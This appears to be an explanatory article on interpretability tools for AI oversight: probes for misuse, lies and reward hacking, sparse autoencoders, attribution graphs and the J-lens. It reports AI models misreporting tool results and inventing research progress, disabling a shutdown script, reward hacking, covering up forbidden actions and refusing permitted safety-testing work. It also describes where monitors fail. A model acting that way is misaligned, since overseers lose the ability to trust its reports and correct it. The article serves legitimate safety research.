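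Activations also seem to contain information that text classifiers miss. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attempted jailbreaks, a probe combined with a small classifier stopped more attacks than two classifiers combined. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same exchanges they used to compare them, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the classifier.

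DeepMind took on a harder problem, because network attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. With errors weighted as above, its chosen probe had a test error of 2.6 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for a plain averaging probe. Two language models prompted to classify requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the cheaper Flash-Lite, had errors of 2.0 and 3.7 percent. The chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

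DeepMind's cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. The cascade accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends the uncertain ones in between to Flash. When Flash reviewed 8 percent of requests, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

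The probe was much weaker against disguised requests. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories, the chosen probe missed 42 percent of them, while Flash missed 21 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. Their probe covers only the user's input, whereas Anthropic's also covers the answer, where a disguised request may be easier to recognise.

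### Probes for lies

Experts know what a request for help with a cyberattack looks like, so they can collect thousands of examples. Examples of a model lying on its own initiative are much harder to collect, because someone has to establish that the model had the correct information and said something else. Most researchers therefore tell a model to lie and hope that a probe trained on these instructed lies will also recognise uninstructed ones.

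The best-known attempt is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). For one probe, they placed the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. They trained logistic regression on the activations at each token except the last five to distinguish the two cases. For a second probe, they used short role-play scenes in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. They tested the probes in situations where the model deceived without being told to, including one about insider trading, according to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026).

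Researchers usually report such results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher lie score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Below 0.5, the probe is more likely to score the honest answer higher than the lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt both probes and gave them new tests. They had three open models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. At first, the false answers followed a prompt that described the character, and the true answers followed an ordinary prompt. A probe could do well on this test by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore repeated it with both kinds of answer placed after the character's prompt.

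In another test, the true answer broke an instruction and the false one obeyed it. A user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, and the probe has to compare "(13)" with "[11]". These are the results for the open model Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Characters, different prompts | Characters, same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
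| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.17 means that in 83 percent of comparisons, the probe rated the wrong but obedient answer as the more honest one. The tests with characters are open to objection, since playing a flat-earther on request isn't deception in the ordinary sense, and a deception probe might reasonably ignore it. But that objection doesn't explain the last column, where a probe that tracks honesty should not prefer "[11]".

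Other studies have found the same weakness with different kinds of lies. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on instructed lies from four open models. The probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on new instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds. Of these other kinds, the probes on Llama did best on a game whose prompts could also tell the model to lie. They were no better than chance when the model faced a possibly harmful use and gave a different answer from the one it would normally choose. Beyond about 560 training examples, more data kept improving scores on instructed lies but slightly lowered scores on the others. This is what one would expect if the probes were learning details specific to being told to lie.

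The drop can be even larger at the threshold a monitor would use. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9 percent of uninstructed lies from an 8-billion-weight model and 2 percent of those from a 70-billion-weight model. According to the paper, the missed lies were subtle, so the detector may not be the only reason for the low rates.

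### When the labels separate something else

Training a probe finds whatever best separates the two sets of labelled examples, even if that isn't what the developer meant to detect. In the *Rift* (2026) experiment, every lie followed a prompt proposing a game of fiction, and every honest answer followed a short direct question. A probe trained on lies about geography also picked out lies about science and history perfectly, but *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game, not lies in general. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites a case in which probes confused falsehood with negation, so that "The sky is not blue" resembled "The sky is green".

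Comparing the probe with one trained on random labels does not catch this problem, because the prompt about a game is present in the activations and does predict the label. To rule out a suspected shortcut, researchers have to hold it constant, as von Klinski and colleagues did with the shared prompt, or reverse it, as they did with the brackets.

They also used this idea to train a better probe. They added questions where the prompt ordered the model to answer incorrectly, and labelled each answer by whether it was correct. In those examples the obedient answer was wrong, so the new probe had to rely on something other than obedience. Its perfect score on the test with brackets was expected, since they designed the training to remove that shortcut, but it also did best on the characters. There are probably other shortcuts. On the newer Gemma 4, a probe from another group scored almost perfectly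 on all three tests for known shortcuts, but only 0.17 when true and false answers shared the character's prompt.

More varied training data also helps. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes that were nearly perfect on the kind of lie they were trained on failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a single direction can detect many kinds of lie, but only those that someone thought to include in the training data.

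A developer could instead train a separate probe for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tried this with 16 kinds. Only 8 of the 16 probes were among the three best at detecting the kind they were designed for. Running many probes also adds false alarms. If 16 probes each had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and their errors were independent, about 15 percent of harmless exchanges would trigger at least one.

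Black-box methods remain strong competitors to probes. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, includes a comparison of several detectors. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a language model reading the transcript did best overall. It could not detect lies in which a model denied knowing something dangerous, because nothing in the transcript shows what the model knows. A probe trained on instructed lies also failed on these cases, even though white-box methods should excel at them. Only a probe trained on the benchmark's own examples succeeded. Unless that probe used a shortcut of its own, the activations contain the information, and the standard training lacks suitable labels.

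The benefit of access to activations depends on the black-box method used for comparison. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, adding activations from a single layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. With that layer, 100 training examples gave a score of 0.92, compared with 0.90 from 3,000 examples without activations. But the black-box version was a tiny network that worked mainly from token counts. A capable language model that could understand the conversation would be a much stronger baseline.

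### Probes for agents

Developers also want to use probes to watch for misbehaviour by agents. One target is reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it properly, for instance by finding the answers to a test. Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, says it found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. These figures cover a broad range of behaviour. Examples in Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) include copying a memorised solution and reasoning about hidden tests.

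Goodfire's researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages whose activations lay furthest along it. One passage described computers designed to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-processing program that secretly stored information it would need later. Since neither passage is code, the direction probably represents more than a style of programming.

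Both passages are about cheating, however, and an agent can process text about cheating without doing any, as when it reads a warning about a known exploit or reports one to its user. A useful probe would need many such cases among its harmless examples, just as DeepMind's probe needed questions about past attacks. Goodfire says its probes work well beyond their training data and catch misconduct that black-box monitors reading the chain of thought miss. If outside researchers confirm this, it would be a stronger argument for white-box monitoring than the savings at Anthropic and DeepMind.

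OpenAI has also adopted activation probes. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, it said it would need to extend chain-of-thought monitoring or add other methods, such as activation monitoring, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By late October 2026, probes were "Layer 0" of the system that monitors its models internally. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four further stages: a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

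The numbering suggests a cascade like the ones for misuse. If the later layers examine only what the probes flag, they will miss any kind of misconduct that the probes' training examples left out. OpenAI can look for such gaps by auditing traffic that raised no alarm. The checks it lists include audits of internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The recorded incidents could be especially valuable for training probes because nobody told the model to misbehave in them. OpenAI would have to keep some of them out of the training data to tell whether a probe had learned to recognise misconduct or just those incidents.

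## Breaking activations into features and tracing circuits

A probe can only find something that its developer has labelled examples of. For years, many interpretability researchers pursued the larger goal of listing everything a model represents and explaining how the pieces combine to produce its behaviour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal to an MRI scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". An auditor with a complete list would not have to guess in advance what a dangerous model might be hiding.

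Early researchers found neurons (the individual numbers that an MLP computes on the way to its output) that seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One neuron in an image model, for example, reacted both to cats' faces and to the front ends of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them. They use sparse autoencoders to do this, and attribution graphs to trace how the separated concepts influence each other and the model's output.

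### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a very large number of activations, often from a single layer. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and calculates a strength for each of its features:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so many features can be completely inactive. There are usually far more features than numbers in the activation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained some autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, an open model whose activations have 3,584 numbers. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

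x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts both halves to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The autoencoder is trained without labels, using a loss with two terms. The first is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time.

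The toy activation (4, 1, 1), three steps of "French" plus three steps of "formal", shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the penalty. Suppose the decoder has learned both directions, its biases are zero and λ is 0.6. The loss is lowest when each feature has a strength of 2.7 instead of 3. The rebuilt activation is (3.6, 0.9, 0.9), with an error of 0.18 and a penalty of 3.24, for a total of 3.42. A perfect reconstruction would have no error but a penalty of 3.6. Some newer designs, including DeepMind's, avoid this shrinkage by penalising the number of active features instead of their total strength.

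Training produces unlabeled directions, so researchers usually have a language model label them. Smith and colleagues showed a model the texts that activated a feature most strongly, along with some that activated it less or not at all, and asked what distinguished them. To check the label, they had the model use it to estimate how strongly other texts would activate the feature, then calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and actual strengths. Researchers can also look at which words a feature makes more likely. In Claude Opus 4.6, one feature most strongly promoted words such as "Russia" and "Moscow".

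Average scores can be misleading because an autoencoder could have 100,000 clearly labelled features that are almost never active and a few incomprehensible ones that are active all the time. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting each score by how often the feature is active. Even a well-labelled feature may be hard to interpret when only weakly active.

### What the unexplained remainder could hide

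The difference between the real activation and the rebuilt one is the part the features don't explain. Suppose the toy activation also contained 0.2 steps of a "deceptive" direction at right angles to the other two. Including it at full strength would reduce the error by 0.04 but add 0.12 to the penalty. The loss is lowest if the autoencoder leaves this direction out entirely, even if the model relies on that small signal.

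The part of the activations that the features fail to capture can greatly affect the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations at one layer with rebuilt ones usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Designs have improved since then, but a good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs explained about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

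A safety search that finds no suspicious features is therefore only weak reassurance, though finding one is a reason to investigate. In its audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined a case where the model had refused to help make safety tests more realistic, saying that this would undermine safety testing. Researchers worried that this odd reason was a cover story. They found no features for concealment or false excuses at that point, other than ones already active on the user's request. This is some evidence against a cover story, but the autoencoder could have missed the relevant feature.

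### From features to circuits

A list of active features shows what information is present, but an investigator usually wants to know what caused the output. An attribution graph maps how features influenced each other, and eventually the output, on one prompt.

To build one, researchers first train relatives of the sparse autoencoder whose features can stand in for the computation in the MLPs. They run the model on the prompt and record which features are active at each token. In the basic method, they then hold the attention weights fixed at the values from that run. This makes the input to each feature a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, from the tokens themselves and from the unexplained remainder:

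contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

The weight of the connection between two features depends on how closely the direction the earlier feature writes matches the direction the later one reads. If one earlier feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the later feature's input. Another with a strength of 3 and a weight of −0.2 contributes −0.6, so together they add 1.4.

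Researchers start with the score of the token the model chose and work backwards, keeping the strongest connections. For "The capital of France is", they would hope to see "France" and "capital" both feeding a feature that promotes "Paris". Sometimes an important path leads back to the part of the activations that the features don't explain, and researchers can't trace it further. The basic method also holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. The resulting graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers can test by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

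### Why Claude reported 491

In Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a tool had returned when the result was wrong or surprising. In one case, the correct answer to a maths problem was 491, but the tool returned 492. The model claimed that the tool had returned 491.

Early analysis found features related to bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user. They computed an attribution graph and found two competing paths. One led from the tool's result through a feature for numbers ending in 92 and promoted 492. The other led from the user's question. The model had already computed an answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and a feature for numbers ending in 91 carried that answer forward. The second path determined what the model wrote, so it reported its own answer instead of the tool's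 result.

Features for deception and deliberate error became active, but on the tokens after 491. A transformer processes text in order, so activity at a later token can't have caused an earlier one. Anthropic concluded that the model wrote 491 because it attended to its own earlier calculation, and then recognised that what it had written was misleading. An investigator who saw only a list of features for the whole transcript could easily have mistaken this recognition for an intent to deceive.

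Training the model not to deceive might therefore do little to stop it from copying its own earlier answer. But the graph explains the choice between the two numbers better than it explains why the model apparently detected the discrepancy and still didn't correct itself. The user received a false report whatever the cause. The most direct test of Anthropic's explanation would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether the model then reports 492.

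### DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They compared an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation, with probes that could use only a few autoencoder features. They expected the limited probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because having only a few meaningful concepts to work with should make a probe less able to rely on accidental patterns.

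The training set had 4,046 prompts, some of which combined harmful requests with jailbreaks. Others put harmful text inside a harmless task, such as counting its words, so that alarming vocabulary alone would not be enough to identify a harmful request. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training set.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using one feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, probes did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

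The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. On familiar prompts, these scored only about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 lower. With the autoencoder trained further on chat, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039. The reconstructions evidently left out some of the information that helped the linear probe generalise.

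This result comes from one task, on which the linear probe did so well that the autoencoders could not have beaten it. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than the probe. But other studies had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on many datasets and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. They knew of earlier successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, but each of those studies had examined a single example, and some had compared the autoencoder with weak alternatives.

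DeepMind's autoencoders were useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmful prompts contained no questions. The researchers fixed this before the final comparison, and the fix probably helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar data flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

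### Two teams change course

Smith and colleagues responded by giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The DeepMind team went further in December 2025, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would judge its work by measurable progress on tasks related to safety.

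One reason was that the team was disappointed with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to reduce reconstruction error without using too many features. In hindsight, it could not tell how useful a given reduction in error was, and it saw no sign that the error would go away. It learned more from practical tests like the one on harmful intent. The other main reason was that models now behaved in ways worth investigating directly. But this behavior occurred over long chains of reasoning and many tool calls, where most existing techniques work poorly.

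The team now tries simple methods first, including black-box ones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read its chain of thought and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. They changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

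Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models' mechanisms, and now puts more emphasis on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account of those mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the team wants monitors that read activations. Claude has also taken part in real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what caused them.

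DeepMind's decision is stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than Anthropic's, because DeepMind tested them against alternatives and found them inadequate. Anthropic mostly decided that other work was more urgent, and it was still using features and attribution graphs in its audits in 2026.

### Could full understanding still pay off?

Defenders of basic research reply that nobody can reliably predict which discoveries will be useful. If researchers drop every question that doesn't produce a practical result within weeks, they may never develop the theory that would make the practical problems easy. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) adds that judging methods by task scores favours those that beat a black-box baseline, whether or not they produce any understanding.

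Nanda and colleagues accept that basic research may produce the most important insights and think some of the field should keep doing it. They also point out that a practical test can measure understanding, for example by having researchers predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. Much of the remaining disagreement is about time, because a theory that takes 15 years to mature would help little if dangerous systems arrive in three.

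The most ambitious recent defence of the original goal also rejects the need for sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. For instance, the neuron for cats and cars may respond to a V shape they share. In image models with ordinary architectural improvements, Cammarata found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the early model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a follow-up on language models, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that researchers could describe MLP neurons concisely and predict their activity.

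If this holds up, it would remove one serious obstacle. Neurons are part of the model, so using them leaves no reconstruction error in which a dangerous concept could be missed. Researchers would still need to get the descriptions right and work out how millions of neurons interact. Others are sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimates that less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the best models is understood. The follow-up isn't an independent check, because Cammarata also co-authored it.

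Even without a complete account of the model, features and graphs can be used to check other white-box methods. Anthropic has since trained language models to describe activations in sentences, which are far easier to read than a graph but may contain invented details. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that when Anthropic applied this method to the 491 case, the description attributed the answer to an earlier calculation, and the attribution graph confirmed it. The two methods aren't fully independent because both use the same model's activations, but a graph computed from measured connections is unlikely to match an explanation that a language model invented.

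## The Jacobian lens: reading the words a model is disposed to say

The features of a sparse autoencoder don't come with labels, but a model's vocabulary is a ready-made list of them. Translating activations directly into words would spare researchers from training an autoencoder or collecting labelled examples. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates activations into words better than the older and simpler logit lens.

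### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the unembedding, which normally scores tokens from the final activation, and applies it to an activation h_ℓ from a middle layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the activation as the model does before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing.

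*J-Space* (2026), an article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, tries this on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Between layers 15 and 30, the logit lens at first lists words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

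The logit lens does badly in earlier layers because it assumes that every layer represents a given concept with the same direction. The direction that represents "spider" at layer 15 may be quite different from the one that makes the model output "spider" at the final layer.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) corrected for this by training a separate translation for each layer to match the model's final prediction. Their tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens, but it tends to skip intermediate steps. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to name the colour of a planet from a description, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the layers, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside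 researcher, explains that the tuned lens skips steps because its translations are trained on correlations. They learn what the model will probably have worked out by the final layer, but an investigator wants to know what the activation contains now.

### Measuring the effect of a small change

The J-lens relies on cause and effect instead of correlation. If researchers change an activation very slightly, the final-layer activations change too, both at that token and at later ones. For small enough changes the relationship is close to linear, so a matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian, can describe it. In a single text, those slopes reflect both the model's general disposition to say a word and the particular use that the text makes of it. To isolate the general disposition, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages the Jacobian over 1,000 passages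 of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

E is the average over passages, over starting positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards. The lens applies this averaged matrix before reading out words:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged, this is just the logit lens.

A toy model with two-number activations and a two-word vocabulary, "spider" and "the", shows the difference. In the final layer, the first number is the score for "spider" and the second is for "the". If the activation at a middle layer is (1, 3), the logit lens treats these numbers as final-layer scores and ranks "the" first.

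Now suppose researchers raise each number by 0.01 in two different texts. Raising the first number changes the final activation by (0, 0.01) in both. Raising the second changes it by (0.02, 0.01) in text A and by (0.02, −0.01) in text B. Dividing by 0.01 gives the columns of each Jacobian:

| | Text A | Text B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Bottom row | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |

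Applying the average to (1, 3) gives (0×1 + 2×3, 1×1 + 0×3) = (6, 1), so "spider" now comes first. The middle layer's second number represented "spider", and the logit lens misread it. That number also affected "the", but in opposite directions in the two texts, so averaging cancelled the effect. With real models, researchers compute the slopes by backpropagation, which is also used to compute weight adjustments in training.

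On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens lists "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with an unspoken step they knew in advance. The J-lens found the step more reliably than the other two lenses on all six, though it only narrowly beat the logit lens on two-step factual questions. On those questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the step changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the logit-lens direction. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is acceptable for a tool meant to show what comes before the answer.

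### What the J-space can do

The J-lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so combining enough of these directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to activations that a few directions can produce, usually at most 25, none with a negative strength. They chose 25 because beyond roughly that number, adding another J-lens direction typically improved the approximation of an activation no more than a random direction would. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10 percent of its variance. In Sonnet 4.5, this part has useful content from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers.

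The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens listed "Soccer", and when they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model said "Rugby". The lens is designed to measure something close to this, so they also ran a harder test. Without using the lens, they averaged the model's activations before it answered "Tell me about" each concept to get a pattern for that concept. They then split each pattern into its J-space part, which had only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. They rescaled both parts to the same size. They did the same with patterns for the unspoken steps in 90 two-step questions. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each swap worked.

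| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88 | 60 |
| J-space part of the pattern | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with J-space contents held fixed | 0 | 6 |

For naming, a swap counted as successful if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. For the questions, the new answer had to become the most likely one. The last row shows that even the remainder's small effect depended mostly on later layers putting the concept back into the J-space.

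The two-step questions test silent reasoning. When the researchers swapped the model's internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" during a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the matching answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, by about 17 percent. This suggests that the model worked out the animal first, and that the effect doesn't arise just because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8". The reviewer finds this persuasive, although in the reviewer's own reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

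The review also highlights an arithmetic example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for which the readout from Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Without using the lens, the researchers found patterns that took effect in the same bands of layers, so the order is unlikely to be an artefact of the lens.

The same J-space contents can also serve several tasks, though less reliably than the France-to-China example suggests. Across 16 tasks involving countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping one concept for another produced the correct new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They mostly failed where the original concept appeared only weakly in the readout, so the lens may have poorly approximated the pattern the model was using in those cases.

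A model can also hold something in the J-space on request. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, "orange" topped the readout at several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout showed "nine" and then "seven". Without any instruction, the target concept almost never appeared. Telling the model that a concept was irrelevant made it appear less often, but telling the model not to think about the concept had about the same effect as just mentioning it. The instruction "do not deceive the user" could therefore put "deceive" in the readout of an honest model.

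### What the model does without it

Sonnet 4.5 can use information that never enters the J-space. When it continued text with lines of a fixed width, it put line breaks in about the right places, which requires keeping track of line length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Swapping the forties for the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65. When the model was asked for the number's first letter, the same swap changed its answer from F to S. But the swap did not affect where the model broke lines. Someone reading the J-space while the model continued the text would have seen no sign that it was counting, whereas in the earlier Spanish example the J-space at least contained the name of the language.

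The deletion experiment shows more broadly which tasks depend on the J-space. At each token, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. The model could still judge sentiment and grammar, answer multiple-choice questions, find the odd one out and pick out an answer from a passage. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, factual recall without a passage, decoding simple ciphers and writing sonnets all fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

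Perhaps the most useful result for oversight came from school maths problems, where the deletion did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues infer that a model does not have to hold the steps in the J-space if it writes them down. If newer models also rely on the J-space when they stop writing steps down, the lens could recover some of the reasoning that chain-of-thought monitors increasingly miss.

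### What an auditor gains and misses

Once researchers have fitted the lens to a model, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual scoring of words. Fitting the lens requires little data. In Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on only ten passages beat the logit and tuned lenses. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that, on the small model GPT-2 medium, tracking only a small set of words while the model writes adds almost no overhead.

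In one audit, testers gave Opus 4.5 invented search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored the results and reported made-up research progress instead. The transcript alone doesn't explain why, but the lens readout at the tokens of the search results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it).

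Other readouts are easier to misinterpret. In one case, Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one, but "hiding" had appeared in the readout before the tool returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Words can appear by association. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list, the readout included "whale", "swimming" and "submarine". An auditor who searches thousands of readouts for alarming words will find some that have innocent explanations, and some readouts make no sense.

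The lens also gives single tokens without grammar. Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary has no token for "blackmail", so the concept appears as "black". A readout of "user", "lie" and "suspect" could mean that the model suspects the user of lying, or that it expects the user to suspect it of lying. To handle longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 words by averaging the model's activations just before each word would naturally appear. It can read "blackmail", but it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Their "oracle lens" takes more compute and uses additional trained models to propose whole phrases. In a blackmail scenario it produced "personal leverage over him", which is much easier to interpret than "black".

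### Correcting the early layers

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Either these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens fails to read it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides good evidence that the noise comes at least partly from the lens. Backpropagation has to go back through nearly the whole model to calculate how an early activation affects the output, and errors can build up along the way.

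The R-lens changes the rules of this calculation without changing the model's output. It holds constant the number that each normalisation step divides by and the curved part of each activation function (which determines how strongly a neuron responds). The R-lens also splits the credit equally between any two signals that the model multiplies, to avoid counting the same effect twice.

For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens found it only at layer 14. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on all but the smallest models tested, and its advantage was greatest on the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. In nearly all the models, deleting R-lens directions for the unspoken step also reduced accuracy more than deleting J-lens directions. The gain for an auditor may be modest, since most concepts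 that the R-lens finds early appear in the J-lens later. There are exceptions, such as at the token "Verona", where the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5 and the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented as preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, addresses another source of noise. The original lens weights every position in its sample equally, although some have very erratic slopes. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens's changes and filters out meaningless tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so applying it takes no more computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that it recovered unspoken steps more reliably than either earlier version. However, tests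 of this kind use steps that researchers already know, while auditors most need the lens to find thoughts that nobody expected.

### Results outside Anthropic

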